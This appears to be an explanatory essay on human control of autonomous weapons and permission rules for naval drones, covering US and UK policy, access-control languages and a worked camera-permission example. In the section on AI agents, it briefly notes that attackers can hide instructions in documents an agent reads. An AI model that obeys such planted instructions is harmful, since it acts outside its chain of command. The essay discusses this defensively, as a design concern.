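Aviation rules are mainly about collisions and crashes. American policy on the use of force by machines is in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, from the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War). The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

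The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. If an operator can stop the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, the system is operator-supervised but still autonomous. In a semi-autonomous system, the operator selects the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flotilla, and the machine may then track it, time the shot or guide the weapon. By these definitions, Aegis is autonomous under an Auto-Special statement and semi-autonomous when an operator selects each target.

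Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. That exemption seems to fit Auto-Special closely. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

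The directive requires an interface that shows operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also report the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise appropriate judgement. If the weapon cannot keep an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

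The directive does not name the posts that may activate a weapon, so each service must specify them in its own orders. It also does not apply to unarmed platforms, autonomous or not, so the frigate's aircraft would fall outside it while carrying only a camera. If the aircraft carried a missile, the watchkeeper's task at the console might look the same, but software that followed a contact for the watchkeeper could become part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, because the definition includes tracking and identifying potential targets.

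The 2023 text may no longer be current. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the latest update as January 2023. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. The memorandum describes "undue bureaucracy" as slowing the adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

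A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its own draft rules, which would write the existing review process into law and require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe route to manual control (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. These records could help an investigator find out whether an operator had a real chance to intervene, which the investigator cannot learn from the text of an order.

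Commentators have focused on what the revised directive should count as a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, even though the software directing it may select the target. It proposes covering any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Aegis is an awkward example for this argument, because policymakers have long treated the whole system, including its software, as a leading case of weapon autonomy. But the proposal would matter for newer command software that assigns targets to many different drones. The limits on what an operator may activate would then apply to the command console as well as to each aircraft's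 control station.

### JSP 936

Britain's nearest equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It puts into practice the ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One of these calls for clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and a defined means of human control throughout their lives. Each major part of the defence organisation must appoint a senior officer to oversee responsible use of AI.

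The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, sums up the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". It says the wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The word "appropriate" leaves as much to local decision as it does in the American directive.

JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including systems that carry no weapons. If the frigate's camera used AI to recognise and follow boats, the project behind it would have to comply, even though the American directive would not cover an equivalent unarmed aircraft. Compliance would probably mean documenting who is responsible and how people keep control. The ship's orders would still determine whether the surface picture compiler may take the camera from the payload operator.

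### Judgement before and after activation

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph published in January, Deveraux (2026) complains mainly that the word "appropriate" is vague. By Deveraux's count, Directive 3000.09 uses it nearly two dozen times, but the word does not specify what a commander should do before activating an autonomous weapon. Deveraux argues that the debate has focused on whether an operator can intervene in the last moments of a strike, and that a better policy would define human judgement across the whole engagement, from weapon design and user training to mission planning and accountability for the result.

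The proposed framework has four parts:

- **Certification:** operators would take a course with tested, simulated missions and receive a formal skill qualification.
- **Authority:** policy would state which level of commander may release which weapon. A joint task force or division might control the most controversial systems, while a brigade or even a battalion could release others.
- **Restrictions:** a planning checklist would cover flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
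- **Accountability:** units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements, perhaps through a database like those for aviation accidents.

Much of this is a permission limit for weapons. The proposal to vary release authority by weapon is particularly practical, because sending every decision to the highest level of command would make the weapon useless in a fast fight.

Deveraux is less convincing in claiming that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when to use them. By that definition, a weapon that searches for ten minutes under supervision and one that searches for ten days out of contact are both under human control, so the definition doesn't help a commander choose between them. The practical recommendations are better than the definition, because the proposed checklist limits time and area and so distinguishes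 the two weapons.

Supporters of limits after activation can point out that no planner foresees everything. A ferry may enter the engagement area, or a crew may try to surrender. Someone watching could notice and stop the attack, whereas a restriction written the day before helps only if its author thought of that case. The Senate committee's requirement for a method of intervention reflects the same concern. A power to intervene also gives the operator a specific responsibility during the engagement, which is easier to train for and review afterwards than a general duty of good judgement.

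An operator whose link is jammed cannot veto anything, and a weapon that must wait for permission may be useless where the enemy can block the signal. Deveraux raises this objection to the current directive. If a weapon cannot obtain guidance, the directive requires only that it end the engagement or obtain operator input before continuing. Deveraux describes a stricter rule, under which the weapon must destroy itself or return to base. The actual requirement is reasonable for a ship that has other weapons available, but it would be harder to accept for a unit relying on a single autonomous weapon to stop an attack.

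Neither approach guarantees much. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an account by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

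Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, with AI helping by pointing out contradictions in the evidence. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons might work in less cluttered places such as the open ocean, but a frigate among fishing boats and ferries is in cluttered waters. The incident supports the case for better information more directly than the case for human judgement. Ramos had the authority to give the order, checked first with the people who could see, and took responsibility at once. A more precise rule about who could authorise fire would not have prevented the mistake.

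## How permission rules are written for software and checked

People fill in the gaps in the orders they receive. An operator ordered to keep the radar silent will probably switch it on if a ferry is about to hit the ship in fog, because the operator knows what the order is for. Software lacks that knowledge unless someone writes it in. Felmlee, Lupu and colleagues (2018) note in *Decision-making in policy governed human-autonomous systems teams* that people interpret the intent behind a rule and occasionally break it when they need to, while rules for automated systems must define behaviour without ambiguity, conflicts or omissions. Many of the techniques for writing such rules come from ordinary computer security, where the problem was deciding who may open which file.

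### Users, roles and permissions

The basic principle is least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every user and program should have only the access needed for the job. Even a trustworthy payload operator who never plans routes should not be able to change them, because this limit reduces the harm that a mistake or a stolen password can do.

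Applying the principle person by person is laborious on a ship with nearly 200 people, who change watch every few hours and move to new jobs every couple of years. Under role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described in 1992, an administrator gives each role a set of permissions and each user one or more roles. When a user requests an action, the software allows it only if one of the user's currently active roles has permission for that action on that equipment.

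On the frigate, the pilot's role might include permission to change the aircraft's route, and the payload operator's role might include permission to switch on its radar. At the change of watch, the new payload operator logs in and takes over the role, so nobody has to edit the permissions. Having operators log in to roles would fill one of the gaps in STANAG 4586, whose requests for control identify a station but not the person using it.

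Combining roles can also give a person more permissions than anyone intended. Someone who covers two posts on a quiet night, for example, has the permissions of both. The usual remedy is separation of duty, a rule that nobody may hold two particular roles, or use both at the same time.

A role also can't express a condition such as "only in daylight" or "only within ten miles of the ship". Newer schemes therefore check other facts as well. One of the most widely used languages for writing such rules is XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language. An XACML request specifies who is asking, what they want to do and to which resource, and facts about the environment, such as the time and place (Dang, Ha and Tran, 2020, *XACs-DyPol*).

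### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Rules about access are called authorisations, but a set of rules for an unmanned vehicle also needs obligations, which require something to happen. Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari, in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, divide each kind into positive and negative:

- A positive authorisation allows an action. The payload operator may switch on the radar.
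- A negative authorisation forbids one. Nobody may switch on the radar while the ship is keeping electronic silence.
- A positive obligation requires an action when certain conditions arise. If the data link fails, the aircraft must climb.
- A negative obligation is a waiver, which lifts a duty in certain circumstances. The aircraft need not climb if a helicopter is above it.

Other researchers use the words differently. In AOPL, a policy language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published in 2008, an obligation can also be a duty *not* to do something. Two engineers who agree to add a "negative obligation" might therefore write opposite rules.

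The designer also has to decide what the software does when no rule matches a request. Under default-deny, it refuses. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this because people notice the mistakes sooner. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, a user soon complains, but if an administrator forgets a prohibition under default-allow, nobody may notice the extra access for years. The argument is weaker on a warship, where a forgotten permission could prevent the crew from turning an aircraft away from a collision.

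Engineers usually divide the checking between two pieces of software. An enforcement point intercepts each command and holds it until it gets an answer from a decision point, which stores the rules. If the decision point is on the ship and an enemy jams the link, the aircraft cannot get an answer. An aircraft that carries its own copy of the rules can keep checking, but the copy may be out of date.

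### When two rules disagree

Suppose the payload operator tries to switch on the radar during electronic silence, and one rule permits it while another forbids it. XACML has several standard methods of combining rules, and they give different results.

| Method | One rule permits, another forbids | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | No decision |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | No decision |
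| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |
| First-applicable | Whichever rule comes first in the list | No decision |
| Only-one-applicable (for whole policies) | Error | No decision |

"Deny-unless-permit" refuses any request that the rules don't mention, but it also lets a single permission override any number of prohibitions, so it is less cautious than its name suggests. A navy that wanted electronic silence to take precedence, and unforeseen requests to be refused, would need "deny-overrides" together with an enforcement point that treats "no decision" as a refusal.

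None of these methods helps much when an obligation conflicts with a prohibition, which computer scientists call a modality conflict. For example, an aircraft whose link has failed might be obliged to climb but prohibited from leaving its height block. Refusing the climb leaves the obligation unmet, so somebody has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

### Self-managed cells

Asmare, Dulay and colleagues at Imperial College London applied roles and rules to the vehicles themselves. In *Management Architecture and Mission Specification for Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2006), they proposed organising a team of vehicles as a "self-managed cell", a group of devices with shared services for finding new members, monitoring events and applying policies. The services report events to each other over a common channel, so a lost radio link, for instance, can trigger a rule.

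In one example, four vehicles survey a house that may contain explosives or hazardous chemicals. Surveyors divide up the rooms, record video and draw maps. An aggregator joins the maps and sends the result to a commander, in this case a manned vehicle. The mission specification lists the tasks for each role and the policies for each task.

When the cell discovers a new vehicle, it checks the vehicle's credentials and equipment. A vehicle with a video camera and a chemical sensor becomes a surveyor, and one with enough processing power becomes an aggregator. Authorisation rules let surveyors send maps to the aggregator and let the commander turn the surveyors' operating modes on or off. An obligation switches the surveyors to relaying messages if some are going out of range. The commander can also download new policies to vehicles during the mission, or enable ones already on board.

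If the rule for assigning a role is too loose, the wrong vehicle can gain that role's permissions. In the example, any authenticated vehicle with a long-range radio can become commander. The scenario has only one such vehicle, so no harm results. But an ally's drone with a long-range radio would also qualify once authenticated, and would gain the commander's permissions over the surveyors. Asmare and colleagues recognized the general danger and suggested that allied vehicles might need lesser roles with access to fewer services. They also planned for the capture of a vehicle by an enemy, in which case the cell would have to isolate it and issue new encryption keys to the rest.

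*A Policy-Based Management Architecture for Mobile Collaborative Teams*, a later paper by Asmare, Gopalan and colleagues, separates reusable policies and mission types from the details of a particular mission. The researchers tested the architecture on devices ranging from small laptops to body area networks, which link electronics that a person wears. These tests are some evidence that the software can run on modest hardware, but they do not show how the rules would perform on vehicles in a real operation.

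### KAoS

KAoS, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, is a set of general-purpose services for writing, analysing and enforcing policies. An administrator writes a rule with a graphical tool, KAoS checks it for conflicts with existing rules, and a separate program called the Guard enforces the resulting policy. The components that a policy governs need not agree to it or contain code that refers to it, so an administrator can change what a robot may do without rewriting its software. The institute's researchers used KAoS with teams of people and ground robots in the 2000s. Bradshaw and colleagues also report its use on standalone sensors and on tactical networks with intermittent connections, conditions that a ship's aircraft would share.

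KAoS describes people, equipment and actions in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records how categories relate. If the ontology lists radars and lasers as kinds of emitter, a rule against using emitters covers both. Whoever writes the rule doesn't have to list every device, but somebody must classify each one correctly. The rule would not cover a new jammer that an engineer had classified only as a "payload".

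At first, KAoS settled conflicts between rules by numerical priority, so a rule with priority 8 overrode one with priority 5. People found it hard to choose meaningful numbers and remember how they compared, especially when rules came from many sources. The developers therefore added ways to set precedence that were closer to the reasons people give. An administrator can specify that a certain person's rules take precedence, that newer rules override older ones, or that prohibitions override permissions. These principles can still conflict. For example, a captain's new permission might contradict an older prohibition from fleet headquarters, and the administrator then has to decide whether date, rank or prohibition matters most.

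A component called Kaa can automatically expand or reduce what a software agent is permitted or obliged to do, within absolute security limits set by administrators. It compares the expected benefit of a change with that of leaving things alone. It is designed for cases where the current arrangement is failing, or where no competent and authorised person is available to change it. This is adaptive autonomy applied to permissions, and its value depends heavily on whether someone can quantify the benefits sensibly.

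### Changing the rules during a mission

A commander may want to change a drone's rules in flight because the situation they were written for no longer exists. Cullen, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Mission Support for Drones*, argue that existing control mechanisms become too inflexible as drones approach real autonomy, especially in joint operations between several organisations. They propose changing policies as events unfold. Dang and colleagues summarise the main safeguard, which is that doctrine and standards set the limits within which the policy may change.

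For instance, doctrine might require a drone to stay above 500 feet over towns, while the mission initially sets a minimum of 1,000 feet. If cloud came down, the software could lower the mission's minimum to 600 feet without asking anyone, but it could never lower it below 500 feet.

Cullen and colleagues say their mechanisms make operations more effective without compromising security or safety. Testing this claim would require comparing fixed and changing rules on the same missions and counting both unsafe and successful actions. The group's next paper on the subject gives a written scenario rather than this comparison.

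Software that enforces permissions needs a way to handle rule changes that affect permissions already in use. If a new rule would forbid a sensor that an operator is using, the software can cut the operator off, let the task finish, or look for another rule that would permit the use. Dang and colleagues built software that classifies such changes and handles them after access has begun. They compared it with Balana, an open-source XACML program, on four collections of between 3 and 266 policies, and their software performed better for every type of update. The policies came from ordinary computing or were randomly generated, so the result concerns the software's efficiency, not its safety on a drone. Dang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that trust in a system's security falls as its policies become more dynamic.

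Some researchers want machines to write more of the rules. In *Dynamic and adaptive policy models for coalition operations*, Verma, Calo and colleagues (2017) argue that fixed rules of the form "when this happens, if these conditions hold, do that" cannot cope with fast-changing operations among allies, and they propose letting the systems make more of the decisions. In a simulation reported in *The Generative Policy Approach for Dynamic Collaboration in Coalition Environments* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2018), devices on a mission created their own access rules from high-level human guidance. Writing guidance is much less work than writing every rule, but an officer who approves the guidance may not have seen the rule that later lets an ally's drone use the ship's sensor.

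### Two drones and a no-fly zone

In *Policy Support for Autonomous Swarms of Drones*, Cullen, Karafili and colleagues work through the rules for drones in a fictional flood. Two allied nations and some humanitarian organisations pool their drones to watch seven places where rivers and flood defences are at risk. A lead drone assigns the tasks. No-fly zones cover clusters of towns, and rebels sometimes attack aircraft.

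One drone picks up a weak distress signal from the crew of a crashed coalition aircraft and goes to search for them. It comes under attack and has to land. The lead drone then sends two others, which would have to cross the no-fly zones to save time and avoid the rebels. One belongs to Nation 1 and the other to Nation 2, and their governments have different rules.

The Nation 1 drone's request goes through these checks:

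1. Did the task come from the lead drone, or from a coalition member in an emergency? If neither, the drone refuses it.
2. Does the route avoid every no-fly zone? If so, the drone may fly without further permission.
3. If the route crosses a zone, the software sends a request to Nation 1's operating base. If the base approves, the drone may cross.
4. If the base refuses or does not reply, the general ban on no-fly zones still applies and the drone stays out.

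The Nation 2 drone needs no approval from its base and may cross a zone whenever a person in the coalition is in an emergency. Both exceptions conflict with the general ban, and Cullen and colleagues give them priority because they are more specific. For harder cases, they suggest the method in *Argumentation-based Policy Analysis for Drone Systems* (Karafili, Lupu and colleagues, 2017), which lets different rules take priority in different contexts.

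The formal rules omit some conditions from the scenario's written description. In the description, Nation 2's drones may cross a no-fly zone only if the zone exists mainly to protect local people and the task is important enough. The formal version checks neither condition, so it would treat a zone around an air defence battery like one over a town. It also does not require the drone's task to be related to the emergency. If a crew were missing in the east, a Nation 2 drone could cross a no-fly zone in the west on a routine flight to look at a river. For Nation 1, the description requires a senior officer's approval, but the formal rule accepts approval from the base without specifying whose.

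Two of the rules also conflict in a way that Cullen and colleagues do not list. Under one rule, a drone refuses any task that does not come from the lead drone, and under another, it accepts a task from a coalition member in an emergency. Their explanation limits the refusal to requests from other drones, but the formula omits that condition. A program that applied the formula literally would find that the crashed crew's request was both refused and permitted. The rules are illustrative, and engineers would presumably tighten them before flying anything, but they show how easily a condition stated in a sentence can be left out of the formula, even when the same people write both.

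The scenario also assumes that every message arrives and that the lead drone survives. Even then, the lead drone, which belongs to Nation 1, must know Nation 2's rules to work out whether Nation 2's drone can take the short route. Sharing those rules could be a security risk, since anyone who has them knows what the drone will not do.

### From PACT to COMPACT

The Configurable Operating Model for Policy Automation and Control of Tasks (COMPACT) covers both what a system may do and how much it may do without requesting approval. British researchers trialled it in 2017. They based it on Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), a scale for pilots that Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency developed around 2000 for the Cognitive Cockpit, a project to help fast-jet pilots manage their workload.

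| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| 1, at call | Gives advice on request | Asks for advice, decides and acts |
| 2, advisory | Offers advice unprompted | Accepts or ignores the advice |
| 3, in support | Acts if the pilot authorises it | Authorises the action |
| 4, direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes the action if necessary |
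| 5, automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |

A pilot can choose different levels for different tasks, perhaps level 5 for releasing decoys and level 3 for changing the route. The important step is from level 3 to level 4, where the pilot's silence starts to count as consent instead of refusal. This makes level 4 a form of command by negation, with the computer as the subordinate.

PACT is an agreement between one pilot and one aircraft. In a force of unmanned vehicles, many people give instructions, which are subject to rules from many sources. COMPACT arranges these rules in a hierarchy, with the law at the top and the tactics of an individual platform at the bottom. The hierarchy makes some conflicts easy to settle, because a platform's tactics should never override the law.

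Ranking rules by source can give a different result from ranking them by specificity. In the flood scenario, permission to cross a no-fly zone in an emergency overrides the ban because it is more specific. If the ban came from a higher level of a hierarchy than the exception, the ban would take precedence and the drone would stay out. Whoever writes the higher rule would therefore have to write the exception too, or authorize someone at a lower level to make one. I think this arrangement is usually safer for airspace, although it requires senior people to foresee more emergencies.

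COMPACT also addresses a problem with certification. A regulator can examine a small program with fixed behaviour much more thoroughly than a planning program that searches thousands of options or learns from data. COMPACT therefore builds the policy manager to a higher standard of integrity than the software it supervises. The planner may propose anything, but the policy manager checks each proposal and keeps the result within bounds. Civil aviation engineers use a similar approach called run-time assurance.

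This reduces the amount of software that has to meet the highest standard, but the policy manager still needs reliable information. If the navigation system puts the aircraft two miles from its true position, even a perfect policy manager will let it fly into the wrong airspace. Blocking an action can also be dangerous. A planner that commands a turn may be avoiding another aircraft, so the policy manager needs a safe alternative when it blocks an action.

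When a proposed action conflicts with a policy, COMPACT sorts the possible solutions by whether they change the goal, the means or the act, and the type of change determines who must approve it. Suppose the goal is to identify a ship, the means is an unmanned aircraft, and the act is a flight through airspace reserved for a helicopter. Flying around the reserved airspace changes only the act, sending an unmanned boat changes the means, and abandoning the identification changes the goal. On the frigate, it would make sense for the aircraft's pilot to approve the detour and for the principal warfare officer to decide whether to abandon the identification.

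Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, also distinguishes giving a subordinate a goal from giving it a plan. A subordinate with a goal may choose any available means, whereas one with a plan should follow it whatever the outcome. Either should report back if it cannot comply. (Miller reserves the word "policy" for a statement of priorities, such as which messages matter most on a crowded network.) The distinction affects how often software has to ask for approval. A detour needs no new decision if the commander specified only the goal, but it departs from the orders if the commander specified the route.

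### Permission levels for AI agents

Recent proposals apply similar limits to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with other software. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, set out four sets of permissions for agents in the Brazilian armed forces:

- In administrative work, an agent would have the most freedom to search and combine data that is not sensitive, such as maintenance records, but could only produce reports and analyses.
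- In strategic work, it could use consolidated intelligence to produce analyses and scenarios, leaving every decision to general officers and the Ministry of Defence.
- In operational work, it could use command data for a whole theatre and propose courses of action, subject to the operational commander's approval.
- In tactical work, it might receive live sensor data from a particular unit or platform, but could only give alerts and suggestions. A person would directly control any action affecting weapons.

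An agent's freedom to act does not increase with its access to live information. A tactical agent might have access to a ship's live radar data yet have less freedom than an agent that sorts maintenance records. This is a sensible use of least privilege, because an agent can read radar data without having permission to act on it. However, the levels restrict the agent and do not specify which human operators may use it or approve its suggestions.

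Braga and colleagues also want every instruction to be traceable to an authenticated source in the chain of command. This matters because an attacker can hide instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. A role check that confirms only the agent's identity would not detect them, since the request would still come from the right agent.

The proposal is a design without a prototype or trial results. Its designers suggest testing a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise to measure how much time it saves, how good its recommendations are, how often attacks succeed, how often people overrule it and how long they take to approve its suggestions. The last two measurements would be especially useful, because if officers approve everything within a second, the approval step probably isn't providing much control.

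*Policy Cards* (2025) gives a more detailed example of such limits written for software. Its sample card for an assistant that plans coalition drone missions prohibits autonomous use of force and requires the assistant to refer any target designation to a person. It also requires checks on the positions of friendly forces and a permanent record of any override. The example is evidence that the format can express these rules, but whether an assistant obeys them depends on the software that enforces the card.

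### What a proof can establish

Once rules are in a formal language, a computer can search them for mistakes. A set of rules is consistent if it never both permits and forbids the same action in the same situation, and complete if it yields a decision for every request. Just twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million possible situations, too many for a person to check. A computer can check them all quickly, or use logic to rule out whole groups at once.

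*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) checks rules written in AOPL by translating them into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which software finds every solution that satisfies a set of statements. The translation treats each rule as a named object, so the software can identify which rules caused a problem. It can also detect when the rules require an action that they do not authorise, such as climbing out of a height block.

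This kind of check could find the conflict over the crashed crew's request in the flood scenario. It would not detect the missing condition about why a no-fly zone exists, because the formal rule contradicts nothing. To catch that mistake, somebody has to compare the formal rule with what the nation's officers meant, or add a requirement for the software to test, such as "no drone may ever cross a zone around an air defence battery".

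Completeness is easy to achieve under default-deny because the software refuses any action the rules don't mention. A proof of completeness therefore holds even if the people who wrote the rules never considered fog, refugees or a captured drone. A useless rule set that forbids every action is also complete and consistent.

Proofs also assume that the facts used by the rules are true. A checker can prove that a drone will cross a no-fly zone only when a coalition member is in an emergency, but not that the distress call is real. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise argue that when access rules depend on context, granting access is riskier if the information about that context is less reliable.

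No proof shows that operators understand the rules, and the languages used to write the rules can make them hard to understand. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that logic-based languages assume a strong mathematical background, and that policies written in the language KAoS uses can be hard to read without graphical tools. Those tools mainly help the person writing the rules. An operator whose command fails needs to know which rule blocked it and who can lift the restriction, so a console that displays only "request denied" is not enough.

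## A worked example of a watchkeeper's permission to turn a camera

The rule that lets the frigate's watchkeeper turn an aircraft's camera but not fly the aircraft is so far only a rough outline. Software can't enforce it until somebody chooses exact values for each part.

Suppose the aircraft flies at 30 metres per second and carries a camera and a laser in one turret. The watchkeeper, the payload operator and the pilot have separate consoles in the operations room. All three share one control station, which controls both the payload and the flight path. A policy manager checks each command before it reaches that station. The values in the table are illustrative, and a real navy would set its own.

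| | Watchkeeper (surface picture compiler) | Payload operator | Pilot | Principal warfare officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and function | Aircraft 1: point and zoom the camera | Aircraft 1: all camera functions, and the laser when ordered | Aircraft 1: route, height and speed, and the camera when safe flight requires it | No direct control; chooses the camera's task and orders any use of the laser |
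| Permitted angles | Up to 90° either side of the nose, 5° to 60° below level | Anywhere the turret can turn | Anywhere the turret can turn | Not applicable |
| Longest use | 10 seconds, then a 60-second wait | No limit | No limit | Not applicable |
| Preconditions | Aircraft following waypoints or circling; camera not tracking; laser off; no launch or landing within 5 minutes | Qualified on the aircraft | Qualified and authorised for this flight | On watch |
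| Who can interrupt | Any of the other three | Pilot, principal warfare officer, and the watchkeeper within these limits | Nobody at another console | Commanding officer |
| On expiry or loss of link | Camera returns to its previous view | Camera holds its view until somebody takes over | Aircraft follows its lost-link procedure | Other posts keep their permissions |
| What the log records | Requests, refusals, commands and returns | Commands and interruptions | Commands and interruptions | Orders and interruptions |

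### Reasons for the limits

The angles need to be checked continuously because the aircraft flies 300 metres in ten seconds, which changes the direction of a contact 3 kilometres off to one side by about 6 degrees. A contact just inside the limit when the watchkeeper asks may be outside it before the loan ends. NATO's draft of STANAG 4586 has a message for reporting how far a turret can physically turn, but the ship's software has to enforce a narrower limit for one operator. An angle limit also doesn't protect any particular place from the camera, because the same angle covers a different stretch of sea whenever the aircraft turns.

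Without the 60-second wait, a watchkeeper could renew the loan every ten seconds and keep the camera all afternoon.

Three people can interrupt the watchkeeper, and they may disagree. British civil guidance for remotely operated vessels, *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, deals with a similar problem by requiring a single designated master at any time, with overriding authority on safety and pollution prevention. On the frigate, the pilot would have equivalent authority over the aircraft's safety. If the principal warfare officer wants the watchkeeper to keep the camera but the pilot needs it to avoid a collision, the pilot gets it.

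When the ten seconds are up, the policy manager has to stop accepting the watchkeeper's commands and send its own command to stop the camera's movement and restore the earlier view. Under NATO's draft, a camera told to zoom in or out continues until another command stops it, and the steering message can also set the camera turning at a steady rate. If the watchkeeper's time ran out in the middle of a zoom, the camera might keep zooming with nobody in charge of it.

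It can still do this if the watchkeeper's console fails, but not if the aircraft's radio link fails. The camera may then stay on the watchkeeper's contact until the link returns. A timer on the aircraft would solve the problem. The standard has no field for the length of a loan, so the manufacturer would have to add one, perhaps through the private messages the draft allows for aircraft-specific features. The draft also includes a heartbeat message, which lets the control station and the aircraft's module each check that the other is still working. Software on the aircraft could treat several missing heartbeats as the end of any loan.

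The ship has to keep the log because the aircraft's module can't distinguish between the three consoles. The standard's messages carry time stamps in milliseconds, so an investigator could match each entry in the ship's log to what the camera did.

### One request, second by second

The payload operator is sweeping the camera along a group of fishing boats about 3 kilometres from the aircraft. The watchkeeper's radar shows an unidentified contact 70 degrees to the right of where the camera is pointing. The turret can turn at 60 degrees a second.

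- At 0 seconds, the watchkeeper selects the contact on the radar display and presses "look". The console sends the contact's position and the watchkeeper's role to the policy manager.
- At 0.2 seconds, the policy manager checks the role, the angle to the contact, the aircraft's flight mode, the state of the camera and laser, and the time since the last loan.
- At 0.4 seconds, it grants the request and stores the current view. The payload operator's console shows who has the camera, a countdown and a button to take it back.
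- At 0.6 seconds, the command to turn the camera leaves the ship.
- At 2 seconds, the camera is on the contact and the picture steadies. The watchkeeper zooms in and sees a trawler with its nets out.
- At 10.4 seconds, the grant expires. The policy manager refuses further commands from the watchkeeper and sends the camera back.
- At 12 seconds, the camera is on the fishing boats again and the payload operator resumes the sweep.

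The payload operator has lost more than 11 seconds to the ten-second grant, and the watchkeeper has had a little over 8 seconds of steady picture. Starting the clock when the camera arrives would give the watchkeeper more viewing time but make the payload operator's wait less predictable. A "finished" button would help both, since recognising a trawler may take only two or three seconds.

The policy manager should store the view as a position on the sea, not an angle from the aircraft's nose. The aircraft has flown about 350 metres since the loan began, so returning to the old angle could leave the camera pointing that far from the fishing boats. NATO's messages include the latitude and longitude at the centre of the picture, which the policy manager can save and use to point the camera back.

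The aircraft may also be following a plan for the camera. The draft lets a planner specify where the camera should point as the aircraft sets off towards each waypoint, and it gives payloads a preplanned mode and a manual mode. The policy manager would have to select manual mode for the loan and preplanned mode afterwards. If it did not switch back, the camera might miss every planned view for the rest of the flight.

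### Two refusals

A few minutes later, a fast boat leaves the fishing boats and the payload operator sets the camera to track it. The watchkeeper asks to look at another contact, but the policy manager denies the request because the camera is in tracking mode. The watchkeeper's console shows that the payload operator is tracking a target, and lists the payload operator and the principal warfare officer as the people to ask. The watchkeeper asks the principal warfare officer, who decides which contact matters more.

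This refusal works only if the payload operator has selected the tracking mode. An operator following the boat with a joystick may leave the camera in the same mode as one who is idly scanning. The software would then let the watchkeeper turn a camera that was in use. A "busy" switch would prevent this if the payload operator remembered to press it. The policy manager could also treat the camera as busy for a few seconds after each manual command. The operator wouldn't have to remember anything, but the software would refuse some harmless requests.

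The aircraft's report on its camera's state may also be slightly out of date, since NATO's draft allows a delay of up to two seconds. The payload operator could start tracking during that time. In this example, both operators' commands pass through the policy manager, so it can use the payload operator's latest command without waiting for the aircraft to confirm it.

On a later loan, a container ship blocks the watchkeeper's view of a contact. The watchkeeper tries to drag one of the aircraft's waypoints to the other side of the ship. The policy manager rejects the change and sends nothing to the aircraft, because the watchkeeper's role has no permission to change the route. The watchkeeper keeps control of the camera for the remaining seconds of the loan. The watchkeeper can also use the console to send the suggestion to the pilot, who may know that the new waypoint is in the helicopter's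 airspace. If the pilot agrees, the pilot enters the change and the log records it as the pilot's command.

The interface standard would not guarantee this refusal. The command that directly steers the aircraft belongs to level 4, but NATO makes the messages that carry waypoints optional at level 3, perhaps so that payload operators can plan their work along the route. This frigate's shared control station also has level 4 because the pilot uses it, so the aircraft would probably accept a new waypoint from any of the three consoles if the policy manager let it through.

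### How far a target moves

The refusal to interrupt tracking follows from the size of the picture. If the camera is a distance *R* from the target and has a field of view of θ degrees, the width of the scene is

*w* = 2*R* tan(θ/2).

At 3 kilometres, a 2-degree field of view is about 105 metres wide. A vehicle at the centre, moving across the picture at 15 metres per second (29 knots), leaves the frame in about 3.5 seconds. After 30 seconds it is 450 metres from where it started.

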